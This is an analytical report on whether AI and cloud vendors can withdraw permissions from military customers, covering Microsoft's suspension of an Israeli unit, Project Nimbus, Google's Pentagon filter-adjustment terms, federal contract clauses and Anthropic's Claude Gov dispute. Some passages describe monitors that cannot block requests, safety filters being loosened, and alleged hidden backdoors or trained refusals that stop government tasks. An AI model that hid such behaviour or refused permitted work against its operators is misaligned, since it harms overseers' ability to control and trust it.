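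The ministry could also take its future business elsewhere. In May 2026, Globes cited estimates that Israeli defence units had recently moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. Microsoft was left mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. The ministry's contract was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale. The suspension can't explain the whole shift, because Israel had been encouraging government bodies to move to Amazon and Google since 2021. The shift still leaves Microsoft with fewer services to suspend if it finds further misuse.

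In internal documents from 2023, Microsoft expected its partnership with the unit to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to +972 Magazine. But employees were protesting against the company's work for the Israeli military, and in July 2025 a group of 60 investors had asked it to review how it dealt with customers who misuse its AI. It is hard to know whether Microsoft would have given up the revenue without that pressure.

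### Detecting misuse

Microsoft could have disabled the subscriptions at any time after 2022, but its head office says it didn't know there was a reason to. OpenAI at least has filters on the Pentagon's networks that examine the content of requests.

Some Microsoft employees may have known more than the head office did. One intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit had informed Microsoft it was running out of server space for audio files, and that "you don't have to be a genius" to work out the rest. In 2026, Microsoft sent investigators to Israel to examine its local sales staff's work with the ministry. Globes reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left after the investigation, along with several managers responsible for governance. The head office suspected that the local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft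 declined to comment on that report, and The Decoder noted that the company's final report doesn't mention the departures.

Microsoft published that report in early June 2026 with five changes to its procedures, which The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026) also described. The company will check national security contracts more carefully before signing them, review its policies as circumstances change, and give employees more guidance on acceptable use. Employees can now report concerns about how customers use Microsoft's technology through a channel called Trusted Technology Review, anonymously if they wish.

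The fifth change is a review of how Microsoft oversees its employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. The only reason the company gave was a general one, that employees need to understand the requirements. But clearances could plausibly have made misuse harder to detect. An employee with an Israeli clearance might know what a military customer was doing but be legally unable to tell the US head office. OpenAI's cleared engineers could face a similar restriction if they saw something on a classified network that their uncleared managers were not allowed to know.

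None of the five changes lets Microsoft read customers' files, so it will still have to rely on business records, employees and outside reporting to find this kind of misuse. Microsoft has good reason to accept this limit, because few governments would store sensitive material with a company that might read it.

A vendor could instead act on weaker evidence. The EFF, a US digital rights group, wants Google and Amazon to commit to suspending or restricting services when there is a credible risk of serious harm to human rights, even without definitive proof of misuse. Under that rule, Microsoft might have acted on the first press reports, but it would also have been more likely to cut off a customer that had done nothing wrong. An analysis in the law and national security publication Lawfare described Microsoft's decision as a private "kill switch" over state surveillance, and argued that companies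 with this power take on new responsibilities.

### The Project Nimbus contract

Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government, including its military, under a joint $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. They won it in 2021, when Microsoft lost the tender. The contract reportedly prohibits them from suspending services to a military unit the way Microsoft did.

The most detailed account comes from an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, which The Wire republished as *No restrictions and a secret wink*. The reporters relied on people familiar with the negotiations and on leaked documents from Israel's Finance Ministry, including a finalised version of its contract with Google and Amazon. They found that the contract forbids the companies to restrict how Israel uses their products, even when that use breaches their terms of service.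 Israel had asked for this because it expected legal challenges over its use of the technology in the West Bank and Gaza.

Israeli officials had similar concerns about Azure. In 2022, the Justice Ministry warned that human rights laws in countries such as France and Germany might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, according to documents obtained for the August investigation. Unit 8200 still went ahead with Microsoft, under terms that allowed the company to cut off the unit's access.

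The reported Nimbus clause relaxes a company's ordinary terms and prevents the company from reimposing them without Israel's agreement, even if it later regrets relaxing them.

A leaked final contract is strong evidence, although the public hasn't seen the full text. Other reporting is consistent with it. The Intercept (2024) reported that "Adjusted Terms of Service" govern Nimbus, but could not establish how they differ from Google's usual terms. Globes wrote that Google and Amazon are believed to have accepted protections that make it hard for them to cancel unilaterally.

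The Intercept reported that Google has often played down or denied the military side of Nimbus. Israel's Finance Ministry, however, announced in 2021 that the project would serve the defence establishment. Google also declined to answer detailed questions from The Intercept about how much of Israel's use it can see and what control it has over the project. Amazon has mostly stayed silent. None of these responses confirms or denies the reported clause.

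Google and Amazon presumably still have the technical means to suspend a customer, since they run the cloud services. Amazon's ordinary terms for its AI service Bedrock also reserve the right to cut off access. If a newspaper revealed that a military unit was using Google's cloud to transcribe the calls of an entire population, a Google administrator could disable the unit's account, much as Microsoft disabled Unit 8200's subscriptions. Microsoft, however, was enforcing its contract against a unit that had breached its terms, whereas the reported Nimbus terms would put Google in breach for suspending the unit, and Israel could take legal action. Google could still decide to suspend the unit, but its lawyers would have a strong reason to advise against it.

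Outside pressure may also be less effective against Google and Amazon because they agreed to build data centres in Israel, partly to keep government data away from foreign regulators. Microsoft kept much of the military's data in the Netherlands, where it had to consider European privacy law, and campaigners used this to put pressure on the company.

Google may also have trouble detecting misuse. The Asser Institute, a research centre for international law, interviewed the lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz in *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel*. He criticised Google for acknowledging that it would be unable to check periodically whether Israel's use was harming human rights, and compared the arrangement to "a blank check" for the Israeli military.

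Sources said Unit 8200 planned to move its recordings to Amazon, but did not specify which contract would cover the transfer. If the unit moved them under the Nimbus contract, Amazon could not suspend its services for the same surveillance without breaking its agreement with Israel.

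## Contracts that limit the vendor's power to reverse: Google's Pentagon agreement and federal purchasing terms

In April 2026, Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks. Like the Project Nimbus contract, it reportedly gives Google no right to stop uses it dislikes. It also reportedly requires Google to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Google could therefore be technically able to restore a limit but have no right to keep it in place. Ordinary US purchasing rules can have a similar effect on vendors whose contracts don't mention safety filters.

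### Google's reported terms

The Information, a technology news outlet, described the agreement on 28 April, citing one person familiar with the matter. A Reuters summary in The Jerusalem Post quotes some of the wording. The Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and Google must help adjust the safety settings and filters at the government's request. Both sides agree that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". But the agreement gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

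Some of these terms are better supported by evidence than others. GigaLaw's *Google Contract Allows Pentagon to Use AI Tools for 'Lawful' Purposes* reports that Google said it had signed a deal for classified work, and that people with knowledge of the deal confirmed it allows use for any lawful purpose. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* also cites a source who confirmed the phrase "all lawful use".

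The Information relied on a single source for the terms that matter most for revocation, Google's lack of a veto and its duty to adjust filters. Reuters could not verify the report. The full details are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026).

Google defended the arrangement as a responsible way to support national security. A spokesperson said it provided API access (which lets the customer's software send requests) to Google's commercial models, "including on Google infrastructure", under standard industry practices and terms. The spokesperson also repeated Google's view that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

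If that description is complete, the Pentagon has no specially trained model from Google, and any relaxed permission is in the contract, the settings and the filters. Google could quickly restore the original settings and filters wherever it controls the infrastructure. The word "including" suggests that some of the models may run elsewhere.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. In a post on X quoted in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), he called the agreement "shameful". He objected that Google could not veto uses, had committed to modify its filters on request, and had settled for "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". His last point fits the reported wording, because "should not be used for" expresses a shared intention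 without clearly prohibiting anything.

Nearly 600 employees had signed an open letter opposing such a deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about a thousand. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that such contracts would make it much harder to tighten the terms later, when the models are more capable.

Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research organisation LawAI, reads the agreement as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He said OpenAI's contract appeared to lack such a requirement, but cautioned that the company had published only a small part of it and that other parts might undermine its assurances.

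### Refusing an adjustment, or undoing one

Suppose a filter blocks military planners' questions about how explosives damage buildings, and they ask Google to loosen it. Under the reported wording, Google has to help unless the purpose is unlawful and so falls outside the permission. But those terms give Google no part in deciding what is lawful, and the Pentagon's own lawyers would normally make that judgement first.

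Google could also object that an adjustment would help with mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, which both sides agreed the system should not be used for. The Pentagon could answer that it has "appropriate" human oversight, but the published wording does not define that term or name anyone to settle a disagreement about it.

Google has a better argument for refusing if the Pentagon asks for a change to the model itself. "Safety settings and filters" would ordinarily mean the configuration and the classifiers, so Google could loosen those and decline to retrain Gemini, which would keep any refusals it had learned in training. Bullock reads the phrase more broadly, to include safeguards within the models. Which reading is correct probably depends on definitions that appear only in the full contract.

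Suppose Google loosens the filter and learns six months later that analysts are using the answers to choose targets with only a cursory human check. The reported terms don't expressly forbid Google from tightening the filter again, but the Pentagon could repeat its request the same day, and Google would again have to help loosen it.

The Pentagon might also treat the tightened filter as a veto. Google could reply that the filter blocks a model's answer but the military still makes every military decision. That distinction would be hard to maintain if the filter took effect during an operation that depended on the model's answers.

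Google's reported duty covers requests to tighten the filter as well as to loosen it. A commander who discovered the misuse could ask for a tighter filter, and Google would have to help. Revocation may therefore be easy when the Pentagon wants it.

Several practical points are unclear:

- how quickly Google must respond to a request, and whether it may offer a narrower change than the one requested
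- whether an adjustment expires
- whether Google may introduce a newer model that refuses more
- what remedy the Pentagon has if Google fails to help

### The "any lawful use" instruction

The wording on lawful purposes follows Pentagon policy. In an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. The strategy also called for models free of usage policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy binds the Pentagon's buyers, but a vendor is bound only if it signs a contract containing the language. Google signed more than two months before the deadline, but Anthropic declined similar terms.

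An "any lawful use" clause weakens a vendor's power to revoke access by removing the usual reason for doing so. Vendors normally withdraw access because a customer has broken the vendor's usage policy, as Microsoft did with the Israeli unit. Once the contract permits every lawful use, a customer that breaks the policy but obeys the law has not breached the contract.

The clause alone doesn't make a model more willing to answer. The reported duty to adjust filters would address some of the remaining refusals, which may be why the Pentagon wanted it.

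Congress could restrict what these contracts permit. In late April, Axios reported that advocacy groups hoped to add military AI safeguards to the annual defence policy bill, and that committees in both chambers were due to work on the fiscal 2027 version that summer. One group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted Congress to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. It also proposed a "five-second rule" to give the human operator of an AI weapon time to think. The Future of Life Institute sought more transparency about companies' dealings with the Pentagon. These proposals would limit the military directly, but none would give a vendor the right to withdraw a permission it has already granted.

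### Ending a contract and continuing to work

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR, governs most purchases by US federal agencies. Its standard terms for commercial products and services, clause 52.212-4, have long let the government end all or part of a contract for its own convenience, even if the vendor has done nothing wrong. The government then pays for the work already done and for reasonable costs that result from the termination.

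An agency that no longer wants a relaxed model can send a notice and stop using it, but the vendor has no matching right. If it regrets the relaxation, it has to rely on a right written into the contract, persuade the agency to agree, or wait for the contract to end. It also can't change the terms alone, because the standard clause, as summarised in SamSearch's *FAR 52.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026), provides for changes by written agreement.

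A developer may have to keep supplying the model even if it has a good claim that the agency broke the contract. The FAR's disputes clause, 52.233-1, requires a contractor to "proceed diligently with performance of this contract, pending final resolution" of a claim arising under it. The contractor must also follow any decision of the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the government. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* traces this duty to a federal statute that lets agencies demand continued performance, and notes that commercial contracts seldom contain anything similar.

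Trope applied the rule to Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for which Google built software to recognise objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees demanded that the company cancel the work. The contract isn't public, but Trope concluded that Google probably had no right to cancel it. If the usual defence procurement rules applied, stopping work during a dispute would probably have put Google in material breach. The Pentagon would also have recorded the failure in the performance files that officials consult when awarding later contracts. Google eventually chose not to seek further Maven contracts, so it left without breaking an existing one.

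The duty to continue may not cover every dispute. Procurement law has traditionally distinguished a claim "arising under" a contract, which one of the contract's own clauses can resolve, from a claim that only relates to it, such as a general breach. The standard disputes clause requires continued work only for the first kind, although agencies can use a longer version that covers both. A vendor might therefore argue that it can stop work because serious misuse of its model is a general breach, but if a judge later disagreed, the vendor itself would be in breach.

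The government is rewriting these texts. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* required Pentagon buyers to use a revised part on commercial purchases from 1 February 2026. The FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, has since begun to turn such interim texts, including the part on terminations, into formal rules. A vendor therefore has to check which version its contract contains. Agencies can still rely on the statute on continued performance, which is separate from the regulation.

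### GSA's rule against unilateral suspension

The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that US government agencies use to buy software. Vendors usually attach their own licence or terms of service, which for an AI company may include its usage policy and a right to suspend customers. GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026) adds its own language to those terms. Under paragraph (w), the vendor may not "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend any rights granted to the Government" unless the contract allows it. A vendor that believes an agency has broken the terms must pursue a legal claim and keep performing in the meantime.

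The exception for what the contract allows probably doesn't cover a right to suspend in the vendor's standard terms, because GSA's language applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the vendor's agreement. A developer that wants such a right would be safer negotiating it into the main body of the contract, which takes precedence over the attached terms.

The paragraph also lets a vendor revise those terms on its own only if the change isn't material. Both sides must sign a modification for any material change. A change is material if it alters the government's rights or obligations, raises its prices, lowers the overall level of service, or limits another government right in the contract. If a developer adds a ban on malware analysis to its public usage policy, the ban doesn't bind an agency whose existing contract permits that work.

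The paragraph protects "rights granted", so whether a developer can withdraw a relaxed permission could depend on how it granted the permission. If the contract promises an agency help with malware analysis, turning off that help suspends a right. If the developer only changed an account setting, under programme rules that let it reverse the change, the agency may never have acquired a right to the relaxed setting. The agency could still complain that the service had become worse than the one it bought. A developer that wants to be able to withdraw a relaxed permission should therefore avoid promising it unconditionally in the contract.

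GSA has also been rewriting its regulation. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, required GSA staff to start using most of the revised parts by 19 October 2026. Contracting officers can choose whether to add the changes to existing contracts. An older contract may therefore still contain paragraph (w) as quoted here, but a vendor with a newer one needs to check the revised wording.

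### GSA's clause for AI

GSA's first draft of a special clause for AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), would have weakened vendors' control much further. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing to answer on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

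The draft did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. Vendors could therefore have kept refusals that a model learned in training, but they would have had to remove filters that enforced their own policies.

The draft treated a relaxation trained into the weights differently. It gave the government ownership of any "Custom Development", which included models customised by training or fine-tuning. If a developer had retrained a model for an agency so that it refused less, the government would have owned the customisation and had exclusive use of it, and the developer would have kept only the original model. At the end of the contract, the developer would have had to delete the custom version from its own systems unless the government directed otherwise. After that deletion, the permissive model would have existed only if the agency had a copy.

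Industry objected, and GSA withdrew the broadest licence. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June 2026 revision limited the government's use to the purposes and scope of each contract or order, and to the model's commercially available features. An agency that bought a model to summarise documents would no longer be able to cite the clause to demand any other lawful use.

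GSA issued the final text of the clause in late September. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that it was a class deviation, an official departure from the existing regulation, effective 19 October. Contracting officers could use the clause before that date and could also add it to existing contracts. It remains policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment. GSA planned to include it in its Multiple Award Schedule, a large set of standing contracts, from 6 November.

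The final clause lets the government suspend its use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem. Published accounts of the final text mention no similar right for vendors. The clause also overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A usage policy can still apply where it doesn't conflict with the clause.

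Vendors must also notify the government within seven calendar days of certain material changes to a model, including those that weaken its safety guardrails or degrade its performance, Will reported. A developer that restored an old filter would be strengthening a guardrail, but the agency might call the result degraded performance if the model stopped answering questions the agency needed answered. A cautious developer would send a notice, though the duty to notify doesn't itself prohibit the change.

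### Why the Pentagon prototype deals may differ

The Pentagon's 2025 AI prototype deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were other transaction agreements. Congress created this type of agreement partly to attract companies that don't want to follow the full procurement rules. It isn't a procurement contract, so the FAR's clauses on termination for convenience, disputes and continued performance don't apply automatically, and neither do GSA's clauses. The Pentagon and the company negotiate their own terms on these matters and can copy the standard clauses.

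This freedom can help a developer negotiate a right to suspend a relaxed permission after a particular kind of misuse, or to replace a model without the Pentagon's approval. But the developer could also accept less control than the FAR would have left it. Google's reported duty to adjust its filters doesn't come from the standard commercial clause.

A Google spokesperson told The Information that the classified agreement amended an existing contract. That contract was probably the 2025 prototype deal, worth up to $200 million, though Google has other business with the Pentagon. The original prototype deals already included plans for joint work on the models. Documents obtained by The Intercept show that all four companies accepted language about "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for military problems. The government had not released Google's contract for classified networks, so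 outsiders could not check whether it includes a duty to keep working during a dispute.

### A suspected breach under each set of terms

Suppose a developer hosts a model for a US agency and has relaxed the model's limits so that analysts can study captured malware. A former analyst tells the developer that the team is now using the model to write attacks on foreign servers. The usage policy forbids this, but it may be legal for the agency. The developer can restore the limits within minutes.

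If the customer were a private security company on the developer's standard terms, the developer could probably suspend access the same day and investigate afterwards. The customer could sue, but the contract would support the developer.

Under a GSA contract with paragraph (w), the developer should leave the access on unless the contract itself allows a suspension. It can tell the contracting officer what it has heard, ask the agency to stop the analysts, and propose a modification that narrows the permission. If the agency refuses, the developer can submit a formal claim, such as a request for a ruling on what the usage policy forbids. For a claim above $100,000, the contracting officer has 60 days to decide or to set a date for a decision. The developer can then appeal to a board of contract appeals or to the Court of Federal Claims, which can take years.

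The attacks could continue throughout that time. GSA's clause also allows an injunction against the government only where a statute explicitly provides for one. Even if the developer wins, it may get money or a favourable interpretation of the policy, but no order requiring the analysts to stop. If the agency bought the model through a reseller, the developer usually can't submit the claim itself and has to persuade the reseller to do so.

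If the agency bought the model under the FAR's commercial terms without GSA's additions, the developer's own licence has more force, and the developer might rely on a suspension right in it. But the disputes paragraph in the standard terms takes precedence over an attached licence, so the agency could insist on uninterrupted service until the dispute is resolved. The developer could suspend access more safely if the main contract expressly allowed this for this kind of misuse.

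Other transaction agreements might let the developer act immediately or forbid it to act at all. OpenAI says it could terminate its Pentagon agreement if the government broke the terms. A developer with such a right would first have to show a breach, and termination would also end the unit's legitimate malware analysis. If the agreement permitted every lawful use, the attacks on foreign servers might not be a breach.

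Under Google's reported terms, the developer would have the least room to act. It could report its concerns and ask the Pentagon to request a stricter filter. If it tightened the filter on its own, the Pentagon could ask it to reverse the change. The developer could also decline to renew, as Google did with Maven, but this would take effect only when the agreement ended. The Pentagon might then be reluctant to let a supplier leave, since it has already threatened to use the Defense Production Act in its dispute with Anthropic. That law can compel companies to supply the government.

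## Claude Gov on classified networks: a model its developer cannot reach

A developer with a contractual right to restore a limit still needs access to the model to do so. Anthropic has no access to Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers, once the Pentagon has installed it on a classified network. Court records describe this arrangement in unusual detail because Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026 and the two sides argued over who controls a model after delivery. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her order of 27 August, and the government did not dispute most of them.

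### What Anthropic hands over

US intelligence and defence agencies started using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon added Claude Gov in March 2025, through platforms that Anthropic's partners run. Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it supplies the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. After that, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users ask. If a newspaper reported misuse of Claude Gov, Anthropic would have no logs to check or account to suspend, whereas Microsoft was able to examine business records and disable subscriptions after a similar report about the Israeli unit.

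Claude Gov is more permissive than the public Claude in its training, its filters and its usage policy. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a second lawsuit over the same dispute, says the company trained Claude Gov to handle classified material better. The commercial model may refuse to work with such material. At least part of the relaxed permission is therefore in the weights.

The commercial Claude also has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but can't block requests or change answers. Anthropic can't read the scores. OpenAI says it runs its own classifiers on the Pentagon's networks, so it could begin a revocation by lowering a blocking threshold, which Anthropic can't do with Claude Gov.

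By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. According to Lin, the activities it permitted included:

- analysis of foreign intelligence
- offensive cyber operations
- certain kinds of intelligence collection

The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to the policy, so if a military user violated it, Anthropic's first legal claim might be against a partner.

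The two prohibitions, like the rest of the policy, are purely contractual. If an analyst gave Claude Gov the location records of a million Americans and asked who had attended a protest, the policy would not stop the model from answering, though a refusal learned in training might. Claude Gov has some of the commercial version's protections, but there appears to be no public list of the requests it still declines.

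The Pentagon knew about both prohibitions and did not at first treat them as a security risk. While the prohibitions were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon also awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### Reversal by replacement

If Anthropic decided that Claude Gov should stop helping with offensive cyber operations, it could try to renegotiate the usage policy, but the installed model would still write attack code. To stop that, Anthropic would have to train a new model that declines those requests, and someone would have to install it in place of the old one.

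The new model must first pass the tests that cloud providers and the Pentagon run on every new Claude model. Evaluators give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with models' baseline results and human answers. Anthropic's only role is to respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests, and the government decides whether to approve the model.

These tests would probably reveal restored refusals. If the old model completed 90 of 100 cyber tasks and its replacement declined 70 of them, the evaluators would notice. The Pentagon could then ask Anthropic to train the refusals out again. A revocation would therefore depend on the approval of the Pentagon, the customer losing the permission.

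The Pentagon can probably keep a permissive model by declining the new one. This is an inference from two of Lin's findings: a new model goes through testing and approval before operational use, and Anthropic can't shut down the old one. Testimony from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, supports it. He said under oath that Claude runs in an air-gapped system and that Anthropic cannot push updates without the Pentagon's knowledge and action, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *when the court said orwellian the pentagon anthropic ruling*.

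This inference concerns only technical control. The contracts might require the Pentagon or its contractor to stop using an old model after a certain date, or let the cloud provider retire it. Even then, Anthropic would have to rely on someone else to remove the old weights and could not itself check that every copy was gone.

Anthropic has some influence over a customer that wants its newest models. An agency that keeps an old model to preserve a permission gives up the newer models' improvements in every task, not just cyber operations. An agency might accept a few restored refusals in exchange for a much more capable model. But the Pentagon can also buy from Anthropic's competitors, so it may not have to choose between an outdated Claude and a more restrictive one.

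Replacement is also slow. Anthropic has to train the new model before testing can begin, and it hasn't published how long the Pentagon's testing takes. ChatGPT Mil took more than six months from announcement to launch on an unclassified network, though that was a first installation. The military unit could keep using the permissive model during the training and testing. The method also works only if the new training reliably restores the refusals, which is a separate technical question.

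### How the dispute began

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons on its own, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with large amounts of data about Americans.

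Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

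On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. The formal papers, dated 3 March, relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41, which let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers of information technology. The Pentagon cancelled its agreement with Anthropic and ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. Anthropic sued in California over the section 3252 designation and the wider orders, and challenged the section 4713 designation before the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that reviews such cases.

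Anthropic had refused to grant a further permission but left the existing ones in place. But the Pentagon justified the exclusion partly by citing what Anthropic might later do to a model the military was already using, so the lawsuits addressed in detail whether a developer can take a capability back.

### Could Anthropic alter Claude during an operation?

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also wrote that the model could "degrade as new data is introduced" and might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

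On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit ordered both sides in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to explain whether and how Anthropic can affect its models before or after delivery, including delivery of updates.

Anthropic said it has no access to the model after deployment on classified systems and cannot operate any classifier or other monitoring tool attached to it. It also cannot push changes or interfere with an operation. Before deployment, the company said, it can shape the model through training. According to a declaration quoted in Anthropic's brief, the company can influence the Pentagon's uses "only prior to operational deployment", and the government then tests the result.

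The evidence on the period after delivery strongly favours Anthropic. Anthropic's own staff, who had an interest in the outcome, provided it, but the government and its contractors run the networks and would be well placed to show a remote connection if one existed. Lin found Anthropic's evidence unrebutted. The government's record didn't describe how a backdoor would work, and the government had retreated from the claim by the time she ruled. A deployed Claude model also doesn't take in new data and change, so the worry about gradual degradation is unfounded.

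Anthropic's answer covers only "existing arrangements" in classified environments, not every government deployment of Claude. Anthropic worked with partners to fix the refusals the CDC encountered with the commercial model, and a future deployment on GenAI.mil might also leave the company more control than it has over Claude Gov.

The government later argued, in a court filing that Lin quoted, that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behaviour before delivery so that the model followed the company's own views on morality and policy. This argument is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic decides how to train each model and evaluators can try only a limited number of prompts. They could miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, such as a refusal triggered by the name of a particular country.

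Lin answered that the government's record contained no explanation of why the Pentagon's own testing would fail to find hidden biases. Lin also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings the customer cannot inspect. OpenAI and Google train their models too, so they could hide a behaviour in the same way.

That left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and its competitors. Anthropic argued that a saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and subverted the model later rather than argue in public. The Pentagon's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth required Anthropic to continue its services for up to six months, and on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". Government officials later discussed working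 with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, for cyber defence.

The saboteur argument is less useful against the milder fear that Anthropic could openly train its next model to refuse certain military tasks, tell the Pentagon about the change and invite it to test the result. This is the only technical way for Anthropic to withdraw a permission on these networks. A Pentagon official who had built operations around Claude could reasonably worry about it without believing Anthropic was hostile.

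### Exceptions granted one call at a time

Michael also wrote in his memo that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He gave details only later, in a 24 March declaration for the lawsuit. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to "call Anthropic in real time to seek authorization" for an exception to one of the red lines.

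Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role. Lin found no evidence that it had sought to restrict operational decisions beyond the usage policies, and she described the alleged proposal as an offer to permit exceptions to those policies. Both accounts could describe the same conversation, since Michael may have heard an Anthropic executive's offer of flexibility in an emergency as a demand that commanders ask a company for permission.

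If Anthropic made the offer, it was proposing to relax a limit one use at a time. For example, a commander facing a swarm of incoming drones might call Anthropic and ask it to let Claude choose targets for the next hour. The permission would end with that use, so Anthropic would never have to revoke it and could refuse the next request.

The arrangement would be hard to run during a war. Anthropic would need someone with the right clearance available at all hours, and that person would have to judge a military situation from a short description. A commander defending against drones may have only seconds. The call would also give the company a say in a particular operation, which a general rule written in advance would not.

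On Claude Gov, the call could change only the contract. If the installed model would choose targets when asked, it would do so whether or not the commander had called. If the model had been trained to refuse, Anthropic couldn't remove the refusal during the call, because the company can't alter a deployed model. An exception that unlocked and relocked a capability would need a setting that someone on the classified network could change. In a vendor-hosted service, the developer could change it.

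### What the two courts decided

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. The court was not reviewing Lin's decision, and the two laws differ in wording. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use, among other things. A US company can more easily fall under section 4713.

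The courts also focused on different kinds of control. Lin found that Anthropic had no access to the deployed model. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), emphasised what Anthropic puts into Claude before delivery. He wrote that the company disables certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and trains the model to follow a written constitution of general principles. He noted Anthropic's admission that it encodes restrictions into Claude, and wrote that these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users.

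The refusals at the CDC are probably among the incidents he meant. Lin saw no malice in them, but the motive may matter less to Katsas's argument than the effect. A model trained on broad principles can refuse in situations its developer never considered, and an accidental refusal leaves a soldier without a needed answer just as a deliberate one would.

The judges in Washington had already raised the issue of future models in April, when they declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. They noted that the Pentagon relies on Anthropic for regular updates to Claude, and that Claude has built-in safeguards against uses the company considers harmful. This concern remains even if Anthropic can't access an installed model, because each new model gives the company another chance to change what Claude will do. The Pentagon can test a replacement and reject it if it is bad, but would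 still lack a good one.

The courts drew different conclusions from an episode during a military operation, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive commented on Claude's use in the operation to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Lin noted that it was unclear from the record whether the executive was concerned about Claude's abilities, the ethics or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. The majority in Washington said a dispute over whether the contract barred the use had left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

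Lin's account gives more reason to doubt that Anthropic tried to interfere. But the majority identified a real weakness of contractual limits in wartime. A supplier's question can make a contractor hesitate even if the supplier has no technical means of stopping the model.

The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon excluded it only after it refused a contract term. *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (Reason, 2026) reproduces this part of the opinion, in which Katsas called the heart of the dispute "contractual". Lin pointed out that the usage restrictions had been in place just as long, and concluded that the Pentagon was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism. The history alone can't establish the Pentagon's motive,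 because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a refusal of the contract term and a public criticism.

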